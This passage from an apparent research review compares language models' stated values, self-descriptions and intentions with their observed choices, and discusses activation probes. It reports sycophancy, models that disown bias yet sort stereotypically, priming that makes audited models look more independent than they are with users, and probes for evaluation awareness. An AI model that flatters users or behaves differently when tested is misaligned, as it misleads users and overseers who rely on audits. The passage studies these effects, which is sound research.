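Some of the deviations are also hard to call inconsistent. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and had a car swerve into one pedestrian to save five, but not into two. Someone could reasonably accept trading one life for five but not two for five. Other general questions ask about people's preferences rather than the model's values. One asks whether people put physical attractiveness before financial success when they choose a partner, while the concrete version asks the model to choose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate".

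Comparing those two concrete versions with each other is more informative than comparing them with the general question. The versions differed only in the names and genders, but GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when answering as Peter and the one with the higher income when answering as Kate. When asked to justify Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and never mentioned gender.

### Whether a hypothetical choice is a revealed preference

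In economics, revealed preferences traditionally come from choices with consequences, such as what people buy. *AI Revealed Preferences* therefore rejects the label for Gu and colleagues' experiment, in which a model that answers that a car should swerve isn't driving a car and has no reason to think it is. On this view, the study compares general statements with specific ones. Chiu and colleagues use "revealed preferences" more loosely, for what a model chooses in a detailed scenario, and their models also only had to reply "Action 1" or "Action 2".

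One reply is that a language model acts by producing text, so saying and doing differ less for it than for people. An instruction to delete a file is also text, but software carries it out and the model then has to respond to the result, whereas an answer to a trolley problem has no such effect. A model may also treat an obvious thought experiment as a request for moral philosophy.

In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with tools in a simulated environment. The two formats produced markedly different value profiles. Multiple-choice answers are therefore a poor substitute for observed behaviour, at least for these items.

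The reason for the difference is less clear. In the tasks, the conflict between values emerged only as the model worked, while the multiple-choice questions put the alternatives side by side. Another language model scored the whole course of each task, but multiple-choice answers needed no such judgement. The values the models showed also depended on the software that connected them to their tools, so measurements of behaviour vary with the method too. Dong and colleagues add a theorem, but it amounts to the claim that the two settings always yield the same values only if they always yield the same behaviour.

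Hypothetical choices can still be worth measuring if they predict what models do elsewhere, and the HarmBench correlations suggest that they sometimes do. In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, rankings built from the values that models expressed in chat replies also predicted behaviour on other prompts sometimes, but not consistently. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in 15,000 scenarios based on Reddit posts asking for advice, and found that the two corresponded only weakly in both humans and models.

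The objection is right about the name, and it limits what the studies in this section can show. They compare a model's general answers with its choices in described cases. Disagreement between the two is still a problem for inferring a model's values from a questionnaire, but agreement wouldn't guarantee that the model acts the same way. The experiments described earlier, in which models had to carry out the task they chose, are closer to what economists mean by the term.

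### What happens when models may decline to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, repeated the LitmusValues comparison with 24 models and changed the answer options. In the forced version, a model had to choose one of two values or actions. In the expanded version, it could also answer that both were equal or that it depends. They combined the two versions into three protocols.

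| Protocol | Stated values | Dilemmas | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forced | Forced | Correlations vary widely between models |
| 2 | Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Correlations rise markedly |
| 3 | Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Correlations fall to near zero or below for many models |

Llama-3.1-405B's stated values appeared to be a poor guide to its choices under the first protocol (a correlation of about 0.2) and a fairly good one under the second (about 0.7), although the dilemmas were the same.

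The explanation is that Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers, which don't show which value comes first, and calculated the rankings from the rest. When models could give neutral answers, they did so in 48.2% to 100% of the stated comparisons, depending on the model.

Suppose a model firmly prefers truthfulness to creativity but has no settled view on privacy versus care. If it has to choose between privacy and care, the wording or order of the options may decide its answer, and that arbitrary answer changes the rank of both values. If it can say "it depends" and neutral answers are discarded, only its firm preference affects the ranking. This removes noise, but it also makes the test easier to pass, because the model's stated values are compared with its choices only where it is willing to commit itself.

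Discarding neutral answers can also distort a ranking. If a model is neutral whenever care is compared with truthfulness or privacy, but prefers care to creativity, then care is preferred in every remaining comparison and looks like a top priority. Discarding can also leave very few answers. A model that is neutral in 95% of the 1,200 comparisons leaves 60 answers, so each value appears in seven or eight of them on average. The researchers excluded a model from the correlations only if it was neutral more than 99% of the time.

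The same thing happens to the dilemmas under the third protocol. Some versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model were neutral in nearly all of them, and the few that remain are not enough to produce a stable ranking of 16 values. By the earlier formula for noisy measurements, two rankings with a true correlation of .90 and reliabilities of .80 would show a correlation of .72. If the reliability of one ranking falls to .10, the observed correlation drops to .25, even though the true correlation is unchanged. With only 16 values, chance can easily push a correlation that small below zero. The low correlations under the third protocol are therefore weak evidence that models contradict themselves.

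Mahajan and colleagues note that their rankings are stable because the models ran at temperature zero, but other dilemmas might still produce different rankings. A split-half comparison like the one described for themes would show the highest correlation each protocol could reach.

The change in wording may also have contributed to the rise. The original stated questions mostly ask which value is more important, while the expanded ones describe the two values as in conflict, as they are in the dilemmas. If the forced baseline kept the original wording, some of the rise could come from the new wording and would also appear without a neutral option.

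The protocol affects whether more capable models seem more consistent. Among 16 models scored on a general capability index, the correlation between capability and consistency was −.20 under the first protocol, .58 under the second and −.04 under the third. Only the .58 correlation was statistically significant.

A study could keep the neutral answers by counting each one as half a win for each value, or by using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. These answers are informative because "it depends" is a claim about the model's choices. If a model gives this answer about justice and then ranks justice differently for humans and for AI systems, the answer is accurate, but a forced comparison would count the model as inconsistent.

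Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make models' choices match their stated values. They put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt, with a definition of every value, and told the model to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. A few small models, such as Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, became slightly more consistent. Many others, including all the Claude models, became less consistent. Andy Liu and colleagues had earlier found that such prompts improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

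These results don't establish that models can't follow their stated values. The prompt left each model to work out which values supported which action, and its interpretation may have differed from the labels used for scoring. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would give wins to every value grouped with its chosen action, including low-ranked ones. For models that had mostly given neutral answers, the ranking in the prompt was based on little evidence. Giving the models a reversed ranking would show whether the prompt influenced their choices at all.

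### Costs implied by medical decisions

Rankings can't express how much more one thing matters than another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated such trade-offs for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They gave language models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease or diabetes, or of children with a fever or persistent crying. In one prompt, the model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

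If p is the probability that a patient has a condition, diagnosing it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm, ruling it out has an expected loss of p times the loss from a missed case, and deferring has a fixed loss. Suppose the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for a deferral. Expected loss is then lowest if the model rules the condition out when p is below 12.5%, defers between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnoses it above 50%. Someone who knows a model's probabilities and decisions can infer the losses.

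The researchers did this with a discrete choice model, a statistical tool from economics. It assumes that cheaper options are more likely, without requiring the cheapest to win every time:

probability of a decision = exp(−its expected cost) / Σ exp(−expected cost of each option)

They then looked for the penalties for each type of error that made the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between penalties are meaningful, such as how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

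The language models also stated which costs they would use. Yamin and colleagues compared the two sets of costs by calculating how often each set, combined with the model's own probabilities, produced the same decision the model had made.

| Model | Stated costs | Costs fitted to decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
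| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

All the models described their own policy poorly, and they generally exaggerated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm. If the model in the example above assigned a missed case a penalty of 20, it would have to defer for a patient with a 10% risk, but its decisions imply that it would rule the condition out. Asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general hardly helped.

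The fitted costs have an advantage in this comparison because they come from the same decisions they are used to explain. That could account for much of Llama's small gap, but not for the 58-point gap for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A high percentage also doesn't prove that a model weighs costs carefully. Some models deferred almost every time in some of the medical areas, and a very low cost of deferral explains nearly all of those decisions.

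The last column of the table shows that the implied policy also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, the model deferred less and its decisions followed a single set of costs more closely. A perfect self-description would therefore have no single policy to match, even for the same patients. *AI Revealed Preferences* accepts this study as a direct test of revealed preferences, although the study's patients were also descriptions and nobody acted on the diagnoses.

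Telling the models which costs to use worked better than giving them a ranking of 16 values. The models' implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but they often fell short of the target or overshot it, and sometimes moved the wrong way. The actual improvement correlated .56 with the improvement the researchers predicted if the models fully adopted the new costs, and .91 with the improvement predicted from the costs the models did adopt.

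### Improving an outcome step by step

Researchers can also test whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, without asking it to describe its values. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models have coherent preferences over outcomes, and that this coherence increases with scale. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making outcomes gradually better. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, it should still prefer A after A is improved.

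Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each of 100 outcomes from the earlier study, forming a seven-step ladder for each outcome. Each model then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair and with the options in both orders. A ladder passes the test against one of these outcomes if the model never chooses a higher step less often than a lower one.

The 16 model configurations passed in 59.5% of cases on average. Scores ranged from 10.1%, for a base model without assistant training, to 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so confusion about the steps can't explain the failures.

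The test is strict, though, because any one of about 14 distinct answers can make a ladder fail. The models ran at temperature zero, so the 20 repetitions added little information beyond the two orders of the options. If each distinct answer had a 4% chance of breaking the sequence, about 44% of ladders would fail, slightly more than actually did. Other measures confirm that the choices broadly followed the steps. On average, a curve that never falls accounted for 93% of the variation in how often models chose each step.

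The test is also lenient in that a model passes even if its choices don't change at all. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves. With reasoning, it had the highest pass rate but also the smallest share of ladders with a statistically significant trend, 58.0%. Some of its apparent coherence may therefore be indifference to the improvements.

The models couldn't give a neutral answer, which creates the same ambiguity as in the forced version of LitmusValues. A person who can't decide between two very different careers may still be undecided after a small pay rise in one of them. Philosophers call this insensitivity to sweetening, and many don't regard it as irrational. A model in that position would have to answer arbitrarily at several steps, and its reversals would look like contradictory preferences even though it had no definite preference.

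Ajayi and colleagues found that reasoning raised the pass rate of all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The smallest, Nano, improved the most, from 25.3% to 58.2%. But GLM-4.5's rate fell with reasoning, from 79.5% to 70.7%. Size had a less consistent effect than reasoning, as GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

Pass rates were lowest for personal freedom and religion, and highest for outcomes about life and species. The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements about freedom and religion found in their training texts. But religion was tested with only one ladder and personal freedom with three, so a few badly spaced steps could have produced the same pattern.

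## Self-descriptions and observed behaviour

A self-description such as "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable" is easier to check than a stated value. Researchers can read a model's replies and see how often it declines, whereas people disagree about what a value requires. Studies comparing self-descriptions with behaviour report anything from almost no agreement to agreement that looks as strong as it is in people. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers correlated and whether the model could see its self-description while it acted.

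### A questionnaire written for language models

That statement comes from the Contreras questionnaire described earlier. Its scores correlated only .09 on average with human ratings of the models' writing. Earlier studies had mostly used personality inventories written for people, so a poor match could have meant that traits such as extraversion don't describe how language models differ. Contreras tested this explanation by writing 300 items about behaviour that researchers had documented in language models, such as hedging or flattering the user. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and 60 were scenarios with four possible replies. All 25 models answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation.

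Factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, sorted 100 of the statements into five scales. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user and showing enthusiasm; deference covers sticking to instructions and withholding judgement; guardedness covers caution with ambiguous requests; boldness covers originality and firm opinions; and verbosity covers unrequested disclaimers, preambles and offers of help. Two separate halves of the runs gave the same five groups. With only 25 models, the grouping may partly reflect the choice of models, and the verbosity scale changed considerably when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models.

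Contreras observed behaviour by sending each of 25 models 20 everyday requests, four for each scale, and collecting five replies to each request, or 2,500 in total. Three judge models each rated every reply except those from their own developer's models. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, with about three ratings per reply. The table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-report and people | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Self-report and people, corrected |
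|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 | .47 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 | .31 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 | .62 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 | .50 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 | .31 | .71 |

People and judges agreed at .51 on average, so the models differ in ways that readers notice, but the self-reports mostly don't reflect those differences. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself almost two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself just below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

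Verbosity is the partial exception. Self-ratings of verbosity hardly tracked the number of words a model wrote (.12), but they predicted somewhat better how often it offered further help (.35).

The choice of judge also matters. Self-rated responsiveness correlated .53 with model judges' ratings and .18 with people's, so a researcher who checked the scale only against model judges would have concluded that it works. The difference between the correlations was statistically significant on its own (p = .04) but would not be after correcting for tests of all five scales. It remained after Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so models' ratings may reflect a common notion of how a helpful assistant sounds that people don't fully share.

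### Why correcting for unreliability does not close the gap

Rearranging the formula for noisy measurements from the first section gives an estimate of what a correlation would be without the noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

For guardedness, people's ratings had a reliability of .62 and the self-reports .975, so the maximum observable correlation between them is .78, the square root of the product. Dividing the observed correlation of −.14 by .78 corrects for this unreliability and gives −.18. For verbosity, the ratings were noisier and the maximum is about .56, so the same correction raises the observed correlation from .40 to .71.

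The correction multiplies the observed correlation by a positive factor, here between 1.3 and 1.8, so it can't change the sign, and a correlation near zero stays near zero. If the true correlation were .50, the product of the two reliabilities would have to be about .03 to produce the observed average of .09. Ratings that noisy could hardly have correlated .51 with the judges' ratings.

The correction also widens the confidence interval. Dividing both ends of the 95% interval for verbosity (−.18 to .70) by .56 gives roughly −.32 to 1.25, which extends past 1, the highest possible correlation. The corrected correlation of .71 is therefore no more certain than the original .40. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

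The correction accounts only for the kinds of error included in the reliability estimates. Contreras estimated the reliability of the self-reports by comparing two sets of runs with identical statements, which can't show the effect of format. Comparing the statements with the 60 scenarios can. The scenarios covered the same 12 tendencies but had the model say which reply it would be most likely to give, and the two formats produced almost unrelated rankings of the models (mean correlation −.067). Each tendency had only five scenarios, so those scores may be noisy. But if two kinds of self-report disagree this much, a difference between what models say and what they do can't fully explain the gap between self-report and behaviour.

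The ratings have a similar limit, because splitting them in half doesn't test whether other requests would give the same result. Only four of the 20 requests were meant to bring out guardedness, and averaging them with the other 16 could hide it. On those four, the correlation with self-reports was .35, though with only six to nine ratings per model, the interval included zero. An earlier version of the analysis showed a positive correlation for guardedness across all the requests, but it disappeared when Contreras fixed an error that had left some statements scored in the wrong direction.

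### Instability within the questionnaire

Contreras's self-reports were very repeatable, with correlations of at least .965 between the two sets of runs. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, reached a much less reassuring conclusion using the PERSIST test framework. They gave 23 models a Big Five inventory and a questionnaire on "dark" traits such as narcissism, with the questions in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to zero, so differences between runs came from question order.

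Larger models were more consistent, but even at 400 billion parameters the answers to a question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The standard deviations between models on Contreras's scales ranged from 0.32 to 0.66, so question order alone can move a single answer about as far as some models differ from each other. A trait score is steadier because it averages eight to ten answers. If the shifts in those answers were independent, a standard deviation of 0.3 per answer would shrink to about 0.1 for the average. The shifts may not be independent, though, because an unusual early answer can influence later ones.

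Conversation history probably explains most of the contrast between PERSIST and Contreras. In PERSIST, the model answered the questions one after another with its earlier answers in context, while Contreras started a new conversation for each item. When Tosato and colleagues removed the earlier answers, small models became much more consistent, but models above 50 billion parameters became less consistent.

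Two changes that might have made the answers more stable did not. Reasoning before answering made the answers more variable in most of the models tested. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models also generally became more certain of each answer, so they seem to have reasoned their way to different answers. Tosato and colleagues also rewrote items that made little sense for a language model, for example replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects". The adapted questionnaires were about as unstable as the originals.

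A single run of a questionnaire in one order is therefore a poor description of a model. But instability doesn't explain the weak link between self-descriptions and behaviour, because the link was still weak after Contreras averaged out most of the instability.

### What a model would be likely to reply

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) calculated the probability of certain replies instead of rating replies. They used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions from chatbot users and advice columns, with five possible replies to each. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and filled in questionnaires about their values and personality. The dataset links a reply to benevolence, for example, if people who scored high on benevolence tended to identify with that reply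 (a correlation of at least .30).

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, given the text before it. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole reply. Song and colleagues then calculated

score for a value = average over questions of (average log-probability of the replies linked to that value)

Ranking the scores gives a profile of ten values, and the same procedure gives a profile of the Big Five traits. For eight open-weight models, the researchers compared each profile with those from a long and a short questionnaire on the same values or traits.

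| Profiles compared | Mean rank correlation, values | Mean rank correlation, traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | .31 | .26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | .28 | .11 |

The comparison in the first row favours agreement because the short questionnaires are abridged versions of the long ones. Their agreement is therefore closer to reliability than to validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense. The low figures in the other rows are still striking, but they depend on a measure that has its own problems.

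Long replies have lower probabilities than short ones. If a model gives each token a probability of one in four, a 40-token reply has a log-probability of about −55 and an 80-token reply about −111. A value linked to longer replies would therefore score lower however much the model favoured it. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with averages per token, and the gap between the rows remained significant. Averaging removes the effect of length, but a reply can also be improbable because it contains an unusual name or phrase. Each value also has its own set of questions, and some sets have more predictable replies than others. Subtracting the average for the five replies to each question would remove much of this difference. Such features of the replies would affect every model alike, which may explain why power ranked higher and hedonism lower than in the long questionnaire for all eight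 models.

The replies do carry some information about values. In a fresh subset of the human participants, people's questionnaire profiles predicted which replies they identified with. But rating how well a reply matches one's own thinking is a form of self-report, so this doesn't establish that a questionnaire would predict what people write. The probabilities of five prepared replies also don't show what a model would write on its own. The prepared replies at least seem plausible for these models, since the most likely of the five typically ranked fourth when mixed with ten replies the model had written.

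Song and colleagues also asked why questionnaire answers look so coherent. Items such as "has a forgiving nature" make the trait obvious, and a model that recognises the trait can answer every related item alike. The researchers rewrote 84 items to make the trait harder to spot, so that "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have run out of things to say. The share of variation in answers explained by the intended trait fell from 49% to 24% in the Big Five inventory and from 53% to 43% in the values questionnaire, though the second drop is less certain. In both questionnaires, the answers agreed more closely with the reply probabilities after the rewrite. The rewritten items may also measure the trait less well, which would lower the share explained but would not as easily account for the closer agreement.

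Role-play produced a similar contrast. When the researchers told models to play certain types of people, such as those over 80 or right-wing, the answers to the long values questionnaire moved in roughly the direction in which those groups differ in a European survey (mean cosine .60). The reply probabilities also moved, but in directions unrelated to the human differences (mean cosine −.03).

### Advice on everyday dilemmas

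Taubenfeld and colleagues matched the self-report and the behaviour more closely. They took 260 questionnaire statements on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, kept the 155 that could apply to giving advice, and reworded them to be about advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became one about recommending that people do so. A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each statement, each with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 of the 2,480 passed.

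In one scenario, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged it preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking. Models were told to commit to one action and answered each scenario 20 times in their own words. Gemini 3 Flash then matched each answer to one of the scenario's two actions.

The comparison with self-reports used only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that obvious answers would not dominate. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch is weaker evidence of a contradiction than it seems, because self-ratings and recommendation rates are not measured on the same scale, and people were themselves divided on these scenarios. A model that advises caution whenever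 most people would, and boldness only in close cases, could reasonably describe itself as unimpulsive.

Self-reports also often failed to predict how the models ranked, a comparison that doesn't need a common unit. Models that gave themselves higher ratings on a trait did not reliably show more of it in their advice. One possible reason is that the models differed little. Even where people split almost evenly, ten models from different families agreed on the same action at least 83% of the time on average. When models behave this similarly, small errors in either measure can reorder them. The result therefore shows that self-reports are a poor way to choose between these models, but not that each model is wrong about itself.

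### Intentions towards a specific behaviour

Broad traits don't predict particular actions well in people either. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. According to the theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have over it, and the intention predicts what they do. Questions based on the theory are about a specific action and occasion, such as whether someone intends to play cautiously in the next 20 rounds of a game, rather than whether they are cautious in general.

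The researchers gave 11 models four tasks:

- **Risk-taking.** In each of 20 rounds of a card game, the model chose how many cards to turn over, knowing that a bad card would wipe out its gains.
- **Sycophancy.** The model judged 52 moral dilemmas, then judged each again after the user suggested the opposite answer.
- **Honesty.** The model answered 30 general-knowledge questions and rated its confidence twice.
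- **Implicit bias.** The model sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" under two social groups.

Before each task, the model rated statements about one of two strategies for it, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring to the user when uncertain. The researchers repeated this for both strategies under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed, giving 54 observations per model and task. They then correlated the ratings with how well the model's behaviour matched the rated strategy. The table shows the average correlation within a model, using attitude ratings for the honesty task and intention ratings for the others.

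| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

Over the first three tasks, answers to questions about a specific behaviour had an average correlation of .40 with that behaviour in the same conversation. For the most relevant Big Five traits, the average correlation was never above .07. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that questions about a specific behaviour match behaviour as well as people's intentions do, which correlate with their behaviour at about .47. However, the human figure comes from comparing different people, while theirs comes from comparing the same model under different conditions.

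Most of their correlations also reflect a single contrast between two strategies, because in every task except risk-taking the observations formed two clusters, one for each strategy. For example, a model might rate its intention to sort words without bias at 6 and its intention to sort them by intuition at 3, then produce equally stereotyped sorting both times. Its behaviour would match the first strategy poorly and the second well, so the correlation between ratings and match would be close to −1 even though the behaviour never changed.

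This is probably what happened in the bias task. The researchers compare the negative correlation to what happens when people try to suppress a bias and make it worse. But the models' sorting changed little between strategies and was nearly identical with and without the questionnaire (a correlation of .98). The simpler reading is that models endorse unbiased sorting and then produce stereotypes anyway. Because the 54 observations are clustered, they also carry much less information than 54 independent ones would, so the published interval of .37 to .43 around the average is too narrow.

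Risk-taking had the weakest positive correlation, but it was the only task in which behaviour also rose with the ratings within a strategy, which is closer to what people usually mean by prediction.

### A common cause or priming by context

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a self-report and a behaviour might agree. One is a common cause, where something stable in the model, such as its training, shapes both. The other is context priming, where the self-report is in the model's context when it acts and influences what it does. Only a common cause can produce agreement when the self-report and the behaviour occur in separate conversations.

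In the sycophancy task, priming explains almost all of the results. Models that had just rated statements about independent judgement practically never gave in to the user. They gave in 43% of the time after rating statements about deferring, and 55% of the time without any questionnaire. For Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, behaviour in the two kinds of conversation was almost perfectly opposed across conditions. Auditors who ask a model about sycophancy and test for it in the same conversation could therefore make the model look much more independent than it will be with users.

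A questionnaire can affect a model's behaviour without mentioning it. After a Big Five inventory, models gave in only 17% of the time, and they turned over 13.2 cards per round instead of 8.9. When a model is given a questionnaire and a task in the same conversation, the task results partly reflect the effect of the questionnaire.

Honesty is the best candidate for a helpful common cause, since most of the agreement between self-descriptions and behaviour remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. But that agreement came largely from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had correlations of .86 to .97, while seven of the other models were at .15 or below. The honesty task's two strategies, matching confidence to accuracy and keeping confidence stable, also aren't opposites, so the researchers couldn't use one of their checks from the other tasks. Over all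 four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations.

The bias result also held up, and its cause must also lie outside the conversation. The self-reports here agreed across conversations but were misleading, so such agreement does not guarantee that a self-report is true.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether a more definite identity would help by replacing the 27 settings with 30 short character descriptions, such as a retired businessman or a zoologist. Self-reports became more repeatable between conversations, and the correlation for intention rose from .53 to .67, but none of the nine models that had lost the link with behaviour regained it.

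### How far the findings can be reconciled

The .40 and Contreras's .09 measure different things. One measures whether a model's behaviour changes with its self-report from one condition to another, and the other whether models that describe themselves differently also behave differently. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example with two prompts.

| Model | Intention to be cautious, first and second prompt | Cautious choices, first and second prompt |
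|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5 | 60%, 80% |
| B | 4, 6 | 40%, 60% |
| C | 5, 7 | 20%, 40% |

Every model makes more cautious choices when its stated intention is higher, so the correlation within each model is perfect. But model C has the highest average stated intention and makes the fewest cautious choices, so the correlation between models is −1.

The two studies roughly agree where they can be compared. Kocielnik and colleagues also estimated how differences in average intention between models related to differences in behaviour. The standardised slopes ranged from −.03 for bias to .24 for risk-taking. These estimates are imprecise because they cover only eleven models, but they do not suggest that stated intentions would rank models much better than Contreras's scales did.

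The contrast between broad traits and specific intentions explains less than it first appears to. Changing the temperature or seed has little systematic effect on a model's personality scores, and Big Five scores from separate conversations under those settings correlated only .01 to .10. By the formula for unreliability, even a perfect relation with behaviour in a separate conversation would appear as a correlation of about .1 to .3. The intention questions had an advantage because switching between two strategies produced large differences in the ratings. The character descriptions allowed a fairer test of openness by raising its repeatability to .61, but its correlations with behaviour in the same conversation still ranged only from −.08 to .21. The doubts about broad traits therefore seem justified, though less conclusively than the original comparison suggests.

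Specific wording isn't enough to make self-descriptions match behaviour either. Contreras asked about habits that show up in ordinary chat, and Taubenfeld and colleagues built their scenarios directly from the statements that models had rated. Both found weak agreement between models. In both studies, the models also described themselves in one conversation and acted in another. Most of the agreement in Kocielnik and colleagues' study disappeared under that condition.

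No study has yet tested the conditions most likely to show that stated intentions match behaviour. Such a study would ask a large panel of models about their intentions towards one behaviour, then test that behaviour in a new conversation, with enough varied tasks to measure each model reliably. If the correlation across models between stated intentions and behaviour stayed near .1, neither broad questions nor noisy ratings could explain it. On current evidence, a stated intention is mainly useful for predicting what a model does next in the same conversation, partly because stating it changes what the model does.

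## Behaviour and internal activations

Asking a model about its tendencies can change its behaviour, as the sycophancy task showed. Researchers can avoid asking by reading the model's internal activations while it works on something else. But they still have to decide which activations represent caution or interest, and they usually base that decision on prompts, ratings or choices. Activation readings can therefore go wrong in many of the same ways as questionnaires.

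### Probes, directions and steering

A language model splits text into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the layer updates using the activations of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's activations to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

A linear probe turns one such list into a score:

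score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The x values are activations, the w values are weights and b is a constant. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations for many texts and labels each text, for example by how cautious it is. A program finds the weights that bring the scores closest to the labels. With thousands of weights, a probe can match its training labels by coincidence. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large weights, and the researcher checks the result on held-out texts, which were not used in training.

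A simpler method is to subtract averages:

direction = mean activations of cautious replies − mean activations of bold replies

Suppose there were only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for cautious replies and (1, 2) for bold ones. Subtracting the bold average from the cautious one gives the direction (2, −1). A new reply with activations (2, 2) scores 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2. The cautious average scores 5 and the bold average 0, so the new reply is slightly closer to the bold average. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated pipeline that produces such directions from a trait's name and description. The subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of replies, so if the cautious ones are also longer, the direction partly measures length. A study by Noël shows that the choice of prompts can also change a direction and its scores.

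Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding half of (2, −1) to (2, 2) gives (3, 1.5), which raises the score from 2 to 4.5. If the replies become more cautious, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the direction can influence caution. A probe may predict well even if steering has no effect on behaviour, because activations contain a lot of information that the model doesn't use for that behaviour.

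### How a probe inherits the faults of its labels

Suppose a researcher trains a caution probe on a model's questionnaire answers under many system prompts. If the answers mostly reflect the model's tendency to pick high or low numbers, the probe will learn to predict that tendency. It will still do well on held-out items from the same questionnaire, because the answers to those items have the same bias. A better test is whether the probe also predicts caution in scenarios or free writing.

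*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) found a confound in earlier studies that trained probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary requests. Those studies treated the probes' accuracy as evidence that models recognise tests. But test prompts often have a fixed layout, such as a question with four lettered options, and ordinary requests rarely do, so a probe that detected only the layout would be just as accurate.

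To separate layout from context, Devbunova used test material and chatbot messages, each with and without a benchmark layout. The starting set was 1,076 questions from three benchmarks and the same number of opening messages from chatbot conversations, matched for length. Another model then rewrote suitable chatbot messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. Opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogues provided the test material without a benchmark layout.

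Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the first two sets, where each layout always appears with the same context, and a paired probe on all four. The four-set design pairs each layout equally often with both labels, so the label could not be predicted from layout alone. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
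|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chatbot requests | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chatbot requests | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe relied on layout. When the rewriting made the requests sound academic but kept them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them as tests.

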